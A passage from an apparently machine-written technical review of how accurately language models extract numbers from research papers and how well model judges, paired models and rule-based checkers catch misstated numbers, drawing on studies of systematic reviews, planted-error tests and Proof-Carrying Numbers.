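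Published reviews also contain extraction errors. Carroll, Scope and Kaltenthaler (2013), in *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews*, compared their own review of hip replacements with two others, one in the BMJ and one from Cochrane, an organisation that produces medical reviews. Both of the others reported using double extraction. For three outcomes, the researchers checked the number of events and patients in each treatment group. Their counts add up to 15 plainly wrong numbers out of 136 (11%), mostly because of one trial that reported percentages without event counts. The BMJ review swapped that trial's group sizes, so it reported 18 dislocations among 91 patients when the group had 89.

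Another 31 numbers (23%) differed because the reviewers made different but defensible choices. In one trial, six of 41 patients needed a second operation on the hip, but three of them were still waiting for it. Two reviews counted six and Cochrane counted three. A model that gave one of these counts would be marked wrong if the answer key listed only the other, so some of the "errors" in the studies of models are probably disagreements of this kind. Such choices can affect a review's findings. Using 13-year data, one review estimated the relative risk of a second operation at 0.33 and another at 0.47, and only the first estimate was clearly different from no effect.

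The literature on data extraction errors seems to contain such errors itself. Saldanha and colleagues describe a study that found errors in 20 of 42 reviews, while Carroll and colleagues give the figure as 20 of 34 for what is apparently the same study.

### Missing values and wrong numbers

Models leave out far more values than they misstate. In *What level of automation is "good enough"?*, Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 in April 2025 on 58 trials from six meta-analyses. Missing values made up 88% of the errors, wrong values 10%, and wrong units under 1%. The rest were descriptions too vague to use. The wrong values included selection errors, such as when a model reported the share of men among all patients (10%) but the key had the share in the treated group (5%).

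The researchers sorted the data into three tiers by how much they would trust automation. Recall is the share of values in the key that the model found, and precision is the share of extracted values that were correct.

| Tier | Kind of data | Recall | Precision | What people should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Study information, such as location and population | 72–85% | 78–98% | Glance at flagged items |
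| 2 | Quality of the study, such as whether patients knew their treatment | 70–78% | Often above 95% | Review the model's judgements |
| 3 | Statistical results | 76% at best | 81–92% | Confirm every value |

The precision ranges for tiers 1 and 3 overlap, so the tiers mainly reflect how much damage an error would do. A wrong trial location rarely affects a meta-analysis, but a wrong event count enters the calculation directly. With the best prompts, 8% to 19% of the statistics the models extracted were wrong. That is close to the 12% to 16% of items that people got wrong in the experiment above, but the papers and denominators were different, so these figures can't show whether the models or people were more accurate.

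The best prompts named the outcomes that mattered in each medical area, which raised recall by about 15 percentage points on average and lowered precision by 0.8 points. Gemini also graded all the extractions, including its own, without seeing which model had produced them. Its grades matched those of human reviewers for 96% of a sample of 900 fields.

Oami, Okada and colleagues found a similar pattern with older models in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* (2026). In May and June 2024, they had ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro extract data from 36 studies of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. ChatGPT-4o made no errors on 81.6% of background items, such as the study's design and participants, but on only 64.4% of outcomes, such as deaths.

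The two percentages use different standards for accuracy. A background item counted as free of errors if about 80% or more of its information was correct, while an outcome counted only if every number was correct. If the stricter standard had applied to both, the gap would probably have been smaller.

The 64.4% figure does not mean that the model misstated more than a third of the outcomes. The researchers classified the errors from the first of three sessions, in which each model filled in 208 outcome cells.

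| Model | Missing | Wrong or invented | Wrong or invented, as a share of cells not missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 62 (30%) | 13 (6.3%) | 8.9% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 26 (13%) | 3 (1.4%) | 1.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 136 (65%) | 6 (2.9%) | 8.3% |

Gemini had by far the worst overall score, with 27.8% of outcomes free of errors across the three sessions. But it put wrong numbers in fewer cells than ChatGPT-4o did, because it left most cells empty. The last column is the most relevant to readers of grounded answers because it approximates the chance that a number the model gives is wrong, though it is based on only 3 to 13 errors per model.

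When the researchers told Gemini to find problems in its answer and improve it, its missing outcomes fell from 136 to 73 and its wrong or invented ones from 6 to 5. But the same instruction raised ChatGPT-4o's missing outcomes from 62 to 77. Telling the models to think step by step made little difference.

When the prompt defines each item closely, almost all of a model's errors can be omissions. In *AI-driven evidence synthesis* (2025), Liu, Lai and colleagues refined their instructions for Claude 2 on three trials until it made no mistakes, then tested it on ten others in 2023. It got 94.8% of 1,873 items right. The researchers attribute all 98 errors to information the model failed to find or infer. Most concerned patient numbers, such as how many people the trial assessed for eligibility, which papers often report only in a flow chart or leave the reader to work out. All 114 event counts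 were correct.

The opposite pattern appeared in a retrieval-augmented system that Simmons, Evans and colleagues (2025) built on Llama 3 70B at the UK Health Security Agency and described in *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline*. They tested it on 173 fields from 24 studies of measures against COVID-19. It seriously misrepresented the study in 37 fields (21%) and invented information in 2, but left out information in only 8. Most of the fields asked for a description, such as the outcomes the study monitored, and a model can nearly always write a plausible one, even when retrieval has supplied the wrong passage. Of the 21 descriptions of participants, which usually contain numbers, 5 were fully accurate and 6 had a major error.

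The choice of papers can affect a system's score as much as the choice of model. *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3* describes a system that scored 72.6% with GPT-4o on one set of papers and 96.3% on another. The developers still judged the system's extraction of numbers inadequate.

### Two models as double entry

One way to catch a model's mistakes is to have a second model extract the same data and to check wherever the two disagree. Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro*, tried this with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models extracted 48 fields from each of eight studies of repeat knee ligament surgery in young patients, for 384 fields in all. An incomplete answer, such as an average without the range, counted as partly correct. Here are the results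 for each combination.

| | Gemini correct | Gemini partly correct | Gemini incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 correct | 315 | 8 | 5 | 328 |
| GPT-5.2 partly correct | 2 | 28 | 1 | 31 |
| GPT-5.2 incorrect | 9 | 1 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 326 | 37 | 21 | 384 |

The abstract gives 365 fields (95.1%) in which at least one model was fully correct. The table contradicts this:

315 + 8 + 5 + 2 + 9 = 339, or 88.3%

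A separate breakdown by type of data also adds up to 339. The paper's results for individual studies rule out the higher figure too. The share of fields that at least one model got right ranged from 72.9% to 95.8% across the eight studies. The overall share could therefore be at most 93.0%, with one study at the bottom of that range and the other seven at the top.

The correction matters because the 95.1% figure is the paper's main argument for using two models. GPT-5.2 alone was fully correct in 85.4% of fields, and adding Gemini raised the maximum to 88.3%, a gain of only 2.9 percentage points. Reaching that maximum would require someone to pick the right answer every time the models differ.

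The study is also small, and all eight papers come from one earlier review by the same research group. A surgical resident who had verified the answer key also graded the models, and knew which answers they had given. Many grades required judgement, such as whether a list of surgical procedures was complete, so this could have influenced the results in either direction.

For double entry, the most important result in the table is that both models got the same 15 fields wrong. GPT-5.2 was wrong in 25 fields and Gemini in 21. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in about 1.4 fields (25 × 21 ÷ 384). Calculating this separately for each paper, to account for some papers being harder than others, raises it only to 1.9. The models must therefore have failed on the same difficult fields within a paper, unless the key was wrong in some of them.

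The grades don't show whether the two models gave the same wrong answer in the 15 fields that both got wrong. Comparing their answers would have exposed all 15 errors if the answers always differed, but none if they always matched, in which case 3.9% of all fields would have passed with an incorrect value. Errors in the 28 fields where both models were partly correct may be harder to catch, because two models that both leave out a range will appear to agree.

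### The chance of sharing a wrong number

Two readers defeat double entry only if both are wrong and their wrong values match. Suppose their error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *m* is the chance that their values match when both are wrong. If the errors are independent:

P(same wrong number) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *m*

If the errors are correlated, both readers are wrong more often. With a correlation of *ρ* between one reader being wrong and the other being wrong:

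P(same wrong number) = [*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))] × *m*

The value of *m* depends on the kind of mistake. In the invented trial, 23 patients on the drug had an event. A reader who mistypes this could write 32, 33, 13 or many other numbers. If ten wrong values are equally likely, two mistaken readers match one time in ten. A reader who takes the number from the wrong place has fewer wrong numbers to pick from, perhaps only the 41 events on placebo or the count from an interim table. If three quarters of these readers choose 41, two of them match at least 56% of the time (0.75 × 0.75). Selection errors are therefore the most likely to go undetected, and models seem to make them more often than other errors when they do give a number from a company filing.

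The correlation between GPT-5.2 and Gemini, calculated from their counts of incorrect fields, is 0.63. The next table uses 0.6 and an assumed error rate of 5% for each reader, or 500 wrong numbers per 10,000. The two values of *m* are illustrative.

| Errors | Chance that wrong values match | Same wrong number, per 10,000 | Share of one reader's errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 2.5 | 0.5% |
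| Independent | 60% | 15 | 3% |
| Correlated (0.6) | 10% | 31 | 6% |
| Correlated (0.6) | 60% | 186 | 37% |

Correlation between two readers' errors alone makes undetected errors about 12 times as common. When the readers also tend to choose the same wrong value, undetected errors are about 74 times as common, and a second reader with a 5% error rate misses more than a third of the first reader's errors. In practice, correlated errors and matching wrong values tend to occur together, because a misleading table leads both readers to the same wrong cell.

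### Where the tenfold fall in hallucinations comes from

One result seems to show that agreement between models works much better than this. Gong, Bang and Shin (2026), in *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, report that pairing GPT-4-turbo with Claude 3 Opus reduced hallucinations from about 2.5% to 0.25%. They credit the method to Khan and colleagues' *Collaborative large language models for automated data extraction in living systematic reviews*.

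In that study, the two models extracted 23 variables from publications on prostate cancer trials. The test set of 17 publications produced 391 answers from each model. GPT-4-turbo hallucinated 2.3% of its answers and Claude 2.8%, which is where the 2.5% comes from. The models agreed on 342 answers, and 0.25% of those were hallucinations. This is about one answer, so the tenfold reduction depends on a single case.

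The two percentages also cover different sets of answers. Most of the hallucinations were among the 49 answers on which the models disagreed, where the rate was 27% for GPT-4-turbo and 41% for Claude. The answers on which they agreed were safer, but someone still had to settle the other 49. A system that used one model's answer in those cases would have kept most of its hallucinations.

A low hallucination rate also does not guarantee a low error rate. The agreed answers were 94% accurate, so about 20 of the 342 were wrong, nearly all because both models missed a value that was in the paper. When both models gave the same value, it was almost always right. Precision among the agreed answers was 1.00, and recall was 0.92. Agreement between the models is therefore a better safeguard against misstated numbers than against an incomplete table.

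The researchers then showed each model the other's answer in the 49 disputed cases and asked it to reconsider. The models then agreed in 25 of them, but only 76% of these new agreements were correct, compared with 94% of the original ones. The disputed cases were harder to begin with, but agreement is also weaker evidence once each model has seen the other's answer, because the answers are no longer independent. Data entry clerks work without seeing each other's entries for the same reason.

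### How independent two models are

Khan and colleagues' accuracy figures suggest that comparing GPT-4-turbo's answers with Claude's missed roughly two fifths of each model's errors. When the models disagreed, GPT-4-turbo was right in 41% of cases and Claude in 50%. They also gave the same wrong answer in about 20 cases, which brings the totals to about 49 wrong answers for GPT-4-turbo and 45 for Claude. If the errors had been independent, both models would have been wrong in only about six cases, and they would not always have given the same wrong answer. In the Japanese transplant registry described earlier, a second operator missed only 12% of the first one's keying errors.

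Both pairs of models shared errors far more often than chance would predict. The pairs were tested about two years apart, and each consisted of models from two different companies. The comparison with the registry is somewhat biased against the models, because typing data from a form is easier than reading a paper. Double extraction by people also seems to remove fewer errors than double entry. It is unknown whether two models share more errors than two people reading the same papers.

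Most of the shared errors in the study by Khan and colleagues were omissions, which coincide easily because there is only one way to leave a cell empty. Shared wrong numbers also occur, though there is less evidence on them. In earlier tests, agents repeatedly misread the faint 8 in the Treasury volumes as a 6, and both GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 ignored the shopping centre's mortgage. In both cases, the document itself made one particular wrong answer more likely, but individual cases can't show how often this happens.

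Adding a third model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. When three models unanimously judged that hidden figures in annual reports could be worked out, experts disagreed in nearly 4% of cases. Li and colleagues merged the answers of three models, mainly by majority vote, and average precision rose by only 2.0 percentage points. Recall rose by 5.9 points, mostly because the other two models filled gaps left by GPT-4o-mini, the weakest of the three, but Grok's recall fell slightly.

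Running one model twice is cheaper but less informative. In the sepsis study, ChatGPT-4o gave consistent outcome data across three sessions only 45% of the time, so repetition would flag many unstable answers. But it can't flag a mistake that the model makes every time, such as misreading an ambiguous column header. The operators in the transplant registry likewise missed more of their own errors than of a colleague's.

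A person and a model might make a better pair, because they seem to make different kinds of errors. People in the extraction experiment made slightly more wrong entries than omissions, while most models mainly left things out. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* reports 92.4% agreement between the model and human reviewers, and errors in 5.2% of the data the model extracted. Vivekanantha and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison in which people verified extractions by Claude models. This approach was 91% accurate and saved a median of 41 minutes per study compared with extraction by people alone.

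When a person checks a model's extraction, they see the model's answer first and may accept a plausible wrong number. Having the person extract the data independently avoids this but saves less time. To choose between the two methods, a review team would need to know how often the person and the model get the same field wrong. Neither the agreement rate nor overall accuracy shows this.

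## Planted-error tests of model-based checkers

Researchers test automatic checkers by planting errors. They take an answer they know is correct, change one number, and see whether the checker's verdict changes. This gives them a known correct value to compare against, which studies of source data verification lacked. Software engineers evaluate their own tests in the same way and call it mutation testing.

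In the invented trial, a tester could start from "On the drug, 23 of 508 patients had an event", change 23 to 32, and give the checker each version separately along with the trial report. The share of altered answers that the checker flags is its sensitivity. The share of unaltered answers that it flags is its false alarm rate. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, subtracts the second from the first:

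discrimination = P(flag | altered) − P(flag | unaltered)

The subtraction matters because some checkers often flag correct work. When Ghafouri gave language models only the final answer of an AI agent working with patient records, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and about the same share of the faulty ones, so their discrimination was roughly zero. To test whether checkers react to any edit at all, Ghafouri also made harmless changes, such as adding a trailing zero to a number, and these had little effect.

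### How the checkers work

A model judge is a language model that reads the source, the question and the answer, then gives a verdict or a score according to written instructions. It usually judges the whole answer at once.

An entailment classifier is a smaller model trained to decide whether one text supports another. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) describes SummaC, which compares each sentence of a summary with every sentence of the source, keeps the best match score for each summary sentence, and averages those scores. If one sentence in ten contains a wrong number, the average can fall by at most a tenth, so a single error is easy to miss. Classifiers are cheap, however. MiniCheck, which has 770 million parameters, matched GPT-4's accuracy on one benchmark at about a four-hundredth of the cost.

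In claim splitting, a language model breaks the answer into separate claims, and then a model or classifier tests each one. The sentence "32 of 508 patients had an event on the drug and 41 of 512 on placebo" would become two claims, and only the first would fail. The widely used RAGAS software has a measure of this kind, which splits both the answer and a reference answer into claims and scores how well they match.

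### Number changes in answers about meetings

In *Evaluation-as-Search*, Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 to build MARC, a judge for assistants that answer questions about meeting transcripts. MARC scores each answer from 1 to 5 for faithfulness and for completeness, and a score of 3 or lower on either counts as a failure.

The researchers took 239 answers that had scored at least 4 on both scales and told GPT-5.2 to put exactly one factual error in each. GPT-5.2 also had to quote a passage from the transcript that contradicted the error, and a program confirmed that the transcript contained the passage. MARC then scored the altered answers.

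| Planted error | Number planted | Caught | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong order or time of events | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| Statement given to the wrong speaker | 95 | 93 | 97.9% |
| Claim reversed | 58 | 55 | 94.8% |
| Invented detail | 18 | 15 | 83.3% |
| Number changed | 56 | 44 | 78.6% |
| All | 239 | 219 | 91.6% |

MARC caught 95.6% of the errors that were not number changes. With only 56 number changes in the test, the 95% interval for the share it caught runs from 66% to 87%. Number changes were therefore clearly harder to catch than speaker swaps, but not clearly harder than invented details.

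The paper is inconsistent about which errors MARC missed. Its table implies that MARC missed 12 number changes and 3 reversed claims, but the text gives 14 and 1. The total is 20 misses either way. The table is more likely to be right, because the text also repeats the table's figures, in which MARC caught 44 out of 56 number changes and 55 out of 58 reversed claims.

All 20 missed answers scored 4. Khairy and colleagues interpret this as MARC lowering the scores for a drop in quality, but not enough to count as a failure. But some of the answers may have scored 4 before the change, in which case the errors may not have affected their scores. Counting a 4 as a failure would catch all 20 errors but would also flag every correct answer that scored 4.

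The 78.6% could be too high, because GPT-5.2 both planted the errors and judged them, and may have chosen errors that it finds easy to recognise. It could also be too low, because the program could confirm only that each quoted passage existed, not that it contradicted the altered answer. A few of the misses may therefore not have been errors.

This test used only answers that MARC had already passed, so it gives no false alarm rate. In a separate test on 90 answers, MARC caught 81% of the failures, and 15% of its flags were false alarms. At least a third of those answers had been deliberately spoiled. In ordinary use, where failures are rarer, a larger share of its flags would be false.

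### Reported values in patient records

Ghafouri's test is closer to checking a number against a source. AI agents carried out tasks such as looking up a laboratory result or ordering potassium in a simulated patient record system. Ghafouri made 416 faulty copies of correct runs, each with one of eight types of error, and had six freely downloadable models judge them. The judges were two Qwen3 models, two gpt-oss models, Gemma 3 and its medical version, MedGemma, and they ranged from 8 to 120 billion parameters.

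Of the eight error types, judges given the whole run were worst at catching reported values that contradicted the patient's record, which they caught in 49% of verdicts. They caught 93% of tenfold dose errors and 99% of swapped units, such as milligrams in place of milliequivalents. A majority vote lowered the rate for misreported values to 35%, because voting discards a correct flag when most judges miss the error. A rule-based program caught 70% of the misreported values.

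The judges' discrimination on misreported values depended heavily on what they could see. Without the values returned by the record system, it was about zero, since they had nothing to compare the reported values with. With those values, it was about 0.63. It fell to 0.45 when Ghafouri also showed them the agent's written reasoning.

### Altered numbers in fact-checking

In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) took claims that fact-checkers had rated true, altered the numbers to make them false, and asked models to judge the altered claims against the evidence. The table shows results for prompts without examples. Gemini, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 answered without extended reasoning.

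| Model | Caught: number raised by 10% | Caught: number replaced at random | Unaltered true claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 89% | 24% |
| o3 | 85% | 89% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84% | 97% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 73% | 91% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69% | 91% | 13% |
| Qwen3 32B | 59% | 85% | 16% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57% | 79% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 56% | 89% | 18% |

The abstract reports accuracy drops of up to 62% for leading proprietary systems, but that figure comes from claims in which hash signs replaced the digits. The models often filled in the missing number from the evidence and called the claim true, which is a different error from accepting a wrong number.

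Every model caught the random replacements more often than the 10% increases. The researchers also wrote the increased numbers out in words, which could also have affected detection. But writing correct numbers in words changed the acceptance rate by less than 3 percentage points for every model except GPT-4o mini, so the size of the error probably explains most of the gap.

The models had no rule for how closely a claim's number had to match the evidence. One model accepted $330,000 as a minor departure from the $300,000 in the evidence, but rejected the same claim when the prompt included examples of altered claims. Such examples also made the models reject more true claims. For Gemini with extended reasoning, they raised sensitivity to 10% changes from 83% to 87%, but raised the share of true claims rejected from 28% to 37%. For Qwen3 without extended reasoning, sensitivity rose more than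 the share of true claims rejected, with the first going from 59% to 74% and the second from 16% to 21%.

Correct rounding also caused false alarms. When Aarnes and Setty changed figures such as 1,025 dollars to "about 1000 dollars", Gemini without extended reasoning rejected 39% of the true claims, up from 17%. GPT-5 rejected 25%, almost the same as before. Incomplete evidence may have caused some of the false alarms in this study, and would be less of a problem for an answer written from a supplied document.

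### Judging the whole answer or separate claims

Gharsallah and colleagues compared model judges with claim splitting on 100 questions. For each question, a language model paraphrased a correct reference answer and then added errors in four steps, changing dates, names and other details as well as numbers. A good checker should give each version a lower score than the one before. The researchers measured this with Kendall's tau, which is −1 when the scores always fall as errors are added.

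Six judges with 4 to 70 billion parameters scored between −0.70 and −0.86. RAGAS, running on GPT-4o mini, scored −0.95. Two cheaper systems, in which an open model split the answer into claims and an entailment classifier tested them, scored −0.94 and −0.96. The fairest comparison uses the same model in both roles. Llama 3.3 70B scored −0.86 as a judge and −0.94 when it only split the answers for the classifier.

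The test favors claim splitting, because a score based on the share of supported claims falls as errors accumulate. The judges had to give a whole number from 1 to 5, which makes it harder to give five versions distinct scores. So the result is good evidence that claim splitting better measures the amount of error, but weaker evidence that it catches a single wrong number. The checkers also compared each answer with a short reference answer, which is easier than finding the right figure in a long document. The experiments come from a 2025 workshop paper, so they do not cover the newest judges.

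### Why a changed digit is hard to catch

Changing 23 to 32 leaves an answer's topic, structure and other claims intact, so a judge that scores overall plausibility is unlikely to lower its score. Khairy and colleagues give this explanation for the number changes their judges missed. If they are right, judges should catch wrong numbers that look odd but miss those that look normal.

The results mostly fit the idea that checkers catch implausible numbers more easily than plausible ones. A tenfold dose or a wrong unit looks wrong to a judge with some medical knowledge, while a misreported laboratory value can look normal until someone checks the record. The fact-checking models also caught randomly replaced numbers more often than numbers changed by 10%.

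A plausibility judge should also be easier to fool when the rest of the text agrees with the wrong number. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested this on 720 correct solutions to maths problems. They changed a number in the middle of the solution, only the final answer, or the final answer and every earlier mention of it. Each new number was close to the original, for example with two digits swapped. The table shows how often three judges accepted each version.

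| Version | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 35B | DeepSeek-R1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| Number changed mid-solution | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Final answer changed throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

A wrong number in the middle of the solution had no measurable effect on any judge's verdicts. The two larger judges usually rejected a wrong final answer, but accepted it more often when the same wrong number appeared throughout, even though that version contained more errors. Their verdicts seem to have depended mainly on whether the solution agreed with its own answer. The smallest judge accepted most wrong answers either way and did not show this pattern.

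This test had no source document, so applying its result to grounded answers is an inference. If judges behave the same way there, they would catch "32 of 508 patients (4.5%)" more often than "32 of 508 patients (6.3%)", because only the first contradicts itself. The second has two wrong numbers, but they agree with each other. Ghafouri's judges discriminated less well when they could read the agent's reasoning, which would also fit this pattern, since the reasoning could repeat or support the wrong value.

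Plausibility does not explain every miss, because judges sometimes identify an error and still accept it. Ghafouri reviewed 40 verdicts in which judges had called a run safe, and in nine of them the judge noted in its explanation that the value contradicted the record. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small judges, also found leniency. Accepting wrong answers accounted for 60% to 65% of the mistakes by its three best judges, although that share depends partly on how many wrong answers they were given. A stricter instruction could help a judge that accepts errors it has identified, but not one that never compares the number with the source.

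### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

Most of the planted number changes imitate transcription errors or invented figures, but Zhu and colleagues more often found correct numbers attached to the wrong thing. These errors may be harder for a checker to catch because the number does appear in the source. Replacing the drug group's 4.5% with the placebo group's 8.0% would be a better test of this than replacing it with 5.4%.

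Ghafouri's wrong-patient errors come closest to this, since in some of them the agent retrieved another patient's data. The judges caught 98% of all wrong-patient errors, but they could see the wrong patient's identifier in the agent's request, and a grounded answer seldom contains such an obvious clue.

The natural failures that Khairy and colleagues collected also differ from the planted ones. Of 1,049 failures, 16.9% involved a count or claim of completeness that the transcript did not support, such as "all three constraints" when the speakers had mentioned only two. Altered digits were not a separate category. But MARC selected these failures, so the collection will underrepresent errors that MARC tends to miss, including changed numbers.

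Gharsallah and colleagues checked whether their model-made errors were as good as errors written by an expert. Two evaluators compared 80 pairs without knowing which was which, and 82.5% of the comparisons ended in a tie. The evaluators agreed only slightly more than chance would predict. Even a perfect tie would show only that the two kinds of planted errors are similar, and the mistakes that models make by accident could differ from both. BUMP, an earlier benchmark, uses only handwritten errors, 889 in all, because its creators found that model-made errors differed systematically from human ones.

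*Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) found that LLM judges' error counts followed planted false findings more closely than planted omissions, and that the pattern was different for errors marked by experts. A checker's results on planted errors may therefore not predict which natural errors it will catch.

### Changed measurements and agreement with radiologists

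Radiology reports contain many measurements, but the largest recent test gives little evidence on whether judges check them, because it tests the summarising models more than the judge. Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, altered terms and measurements in the original reports, for example changing 1.5 cm to 3.3 mm. Models then summarised the altered reports for patients, and a judge assessed whether the summaries reflected the changes.

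The paper gives no miss rate for measurements. It lists them among the changes that MedGemma missed least often as a judge, but the judges' form for recording findings had no field for size. The scoring rules also accepted "mild enlargement" in place of a measurement, so a summary could pass without stating any number.

Paschali and colleagues validated their main judge, GPT-5, against two radiologists. They report that the judge agreed with the radiologists (overall F1 of 0.55 to 0.56) about as well as the radiologists agreed with each other (0.53). Neither level of agreement is high. On the three yes-or-no ratings, the judge's scores against the radiologists ranged from 0.52 to 0.59, while two people who answered independently with the same share of yeses would score about 0.50. Matching the agreement between experts is weak evidence of accuracy when the experts barely agree, whereas in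 a planted-error test the tester at least knows the right verdict.

### How many flags are false alarms

Even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms when most answers are correct. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of runs contained an error, only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be real. If 5% of runs did, 63% would be real.

Those figures cover all eight types of error, and misreported values are harder to catch. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers contain a misstated number. A judge with Ghafouri's average rates, 49% sensitivity and 6% false alarms, would flag about 25 of the 50 wrong answers and 57 of the 950 correct ones, so about 70% of its flags would be false.

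At GPT-5's rates in *NumPert*, a judge checking 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, would catch 43 of the errors (86%) but also flag 228 of the 950 correct answers (24%). An evaluator who counted all 271 flags as errors, without correcting for the judge's mistakes, would report that 27% of answers were wrong when the true figure was 5%.

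## Matching numbers to sources by rule

A rule-based program caught more of the misreported values in Ghafouri's patient records than the model judges did. The simplest program of this kind extracts every number from an answer, searches the source for each one, and flags those it can't find. It needs no language model, gives the same result every time, and shows why it flagged a number. Its weakness is that it ignores the sentences around the numbers.

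### Extracting and searching

The program first finds each run of digits, with its sign, decimal point, unit and any scale word such as "million". It then converts the numbers to a standard form. For the Gujarat accounts, Tamang and colleagues handled Indian digit grouping (in which 1,00,000 is a hundred thousand), brackets that mark negative amounts, and the lakh and crore units. Finally, the program applies a matching rule. When Tamang and colleagues scored answers against the correct figures, they accepted a difference of 0.5%, so 48,964.89 matched 48,964.9. In a separate test, they checked whether every figure in an answer appeared in the text the system had retrieved.

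A single tolerance doesn't suit every kind of number. A tolerance of 0.5% would match the year 2016 with 2024, because 0.5% of 2024 is about 10. The tutorial *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) avoids this by setting a separate tolerance for each quantity.

Here is how a plain search would treat the five sentences about the invented trial.

| Sentence in the answer | Search of the trial report | Outcome |
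|---|---|---|
| "On the drug, 32 of 508 patients had an event." | 32 not found | Error caught |
| "On the drug, 8.0% of patients had an event." | Found | Error missed |
| "On the drug, 23 of 512 patients had an event." | Both found | Error missed |
| "The drug reduced events by 3.5%." | 3.5 not found | Error caught |
| "The drug reduced the risk of an event by about 43%." | 43 not found | False alarm |

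The search misses both selection errors because the report contains those numbers, but for the other group. It would probably miss many of the errors in Zhu and colleagues' company filings for the same reason. It catches the "3.5%" by luck, since it would also flag the correct "3.5 percentage points". It would miss the 32 if the report also mentioned 32 hospitals.

*Nomad* (2026), a system that writes research reports, looks for each number in the sources cited near it before trying those cited elsewhere in the report. If a passage has its own citation but its number appears only in a source cited elsewhere, Nomad labels the number as misattributed. This can catch a number taken from the wrong document, but it can't catch one taken from the wrong row of the right document.

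### Coincidental matches

Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, measured how often a match is a coincidence. Language models used tweets to draft reports on three disasters. A program then searched each day's tweets for the numbers in the drafts and in that day's official reports. Kumar checked samples of the results by hand.

| Result of the search | Sample | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
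| Official figure found in the tweets | 25 | 21 (84%) |
| Draft's figure found in the tweets | 25 | 1 (4%) |
| Official figure not found in the tweets | 50 | 5 (10%) |

The drafts took most of their figures from the tweets, so a matching number in the tweets nearly always referred to the same thing. Most of the official figures came from elsewhere, and those that also appeared in the tweets were usually common numbers that referred to something else there. A figure that a model invents is more like the official ones, because it doesn't come from the source either.

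The program found 14% to 20% of the official figures in the tweets. If the 25 checked matches are typical, about 12% to 16% of all official figures matched by coincidence, and an invented figure might pass about as often. This estimate is rough, and the rate would be higher for small or round numbers and for longer sources.

Even when a number comes from the source, its value may not show which part it came from, because the same number can appear in several places. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, tested a simple search that linked each number in summaries of basketball games to any field in the statistics with the same value. Only 35% to 46% of these links were right.

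### False alarms

Some false alarms come from formatting. In *VERITYGATE*, Gupta (2026) tested a checker on explanations of credit card recommendations. The model lists the numbers used in each claim, and the checker looks for the same characters in the evidence, so it rejects 2400.0 if the evidence has 2400.00. It counted 388 number errors in 150 explanations by GPT-4o mini and none in those by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gupta doesn't separate formatting differences from wrong values, so these counts don't show how often the models misstated a number. In a small test, three people all accepted four statements that the checker had rejected mainly because of trailing zeros. Comparing values instead of characters would remove these false alarms.

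Numbers that the model calculated correctly are harder to handle. The program could accept any number that it can calculate from two numbers in the source, which would clear some of them. But a source with 100 numbers has 4,950 pairs, and their ratios would cover almost every whole percentage from 1 to 100, so the program would accept nearly any percentage, right or wrong. To check a calculated number properly, the program needs the calculation that was meant to produce it.

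*Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026) reports that rule-based detectors found all 27 planted defects and raised no false alarms on clean inputs, but at most 13 of the defects involved numbers, because 14 concerned style or generated code. The false alarm count also excluded any alarm other than the one each planted defect was meant to trigger.

### Proof-Carrying Numbers

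A program can check more if the model states which source value each number represents. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) describes such a system, developed at the World Bank. It works with structured data, such as a statistical database, and has four steps.

1. The system retrieves the data as claim records. Each record contains an identifier, the indicator (what the number measures), the entity, the time, the reference value, the unit, and metadata such as the dataset's version. One record might state that GDP growth in the Philippines in 2024 was 5.7%.
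2. The model writes its answer and puts a tag around each number with the identifier of the matching record.
3. A program looks up the record, converts the displayed number to the record's unit, and compares the two values under a policy that states which matching rules apply.
4. The interface shows the result. A number that passes gets a check mark and details of its source, and a number that fails gets a warning. A number without a tag appears with no mark.

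There are four matching rules. In the table, *v* is the displayed number and *r* is the reference value.

| Rule | Condition for a match | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | *v* = *r* | 5.7 for 5.7 |
| Rounded | round(*v*, *d*) = round(*r*, *d*), for *d* decimal places | 5.7 for 5.692, with *d* = 1 |
| Alias | *v* × *s* = *r*, for some permitted scale *s* | 150 million for 150,000,000 |
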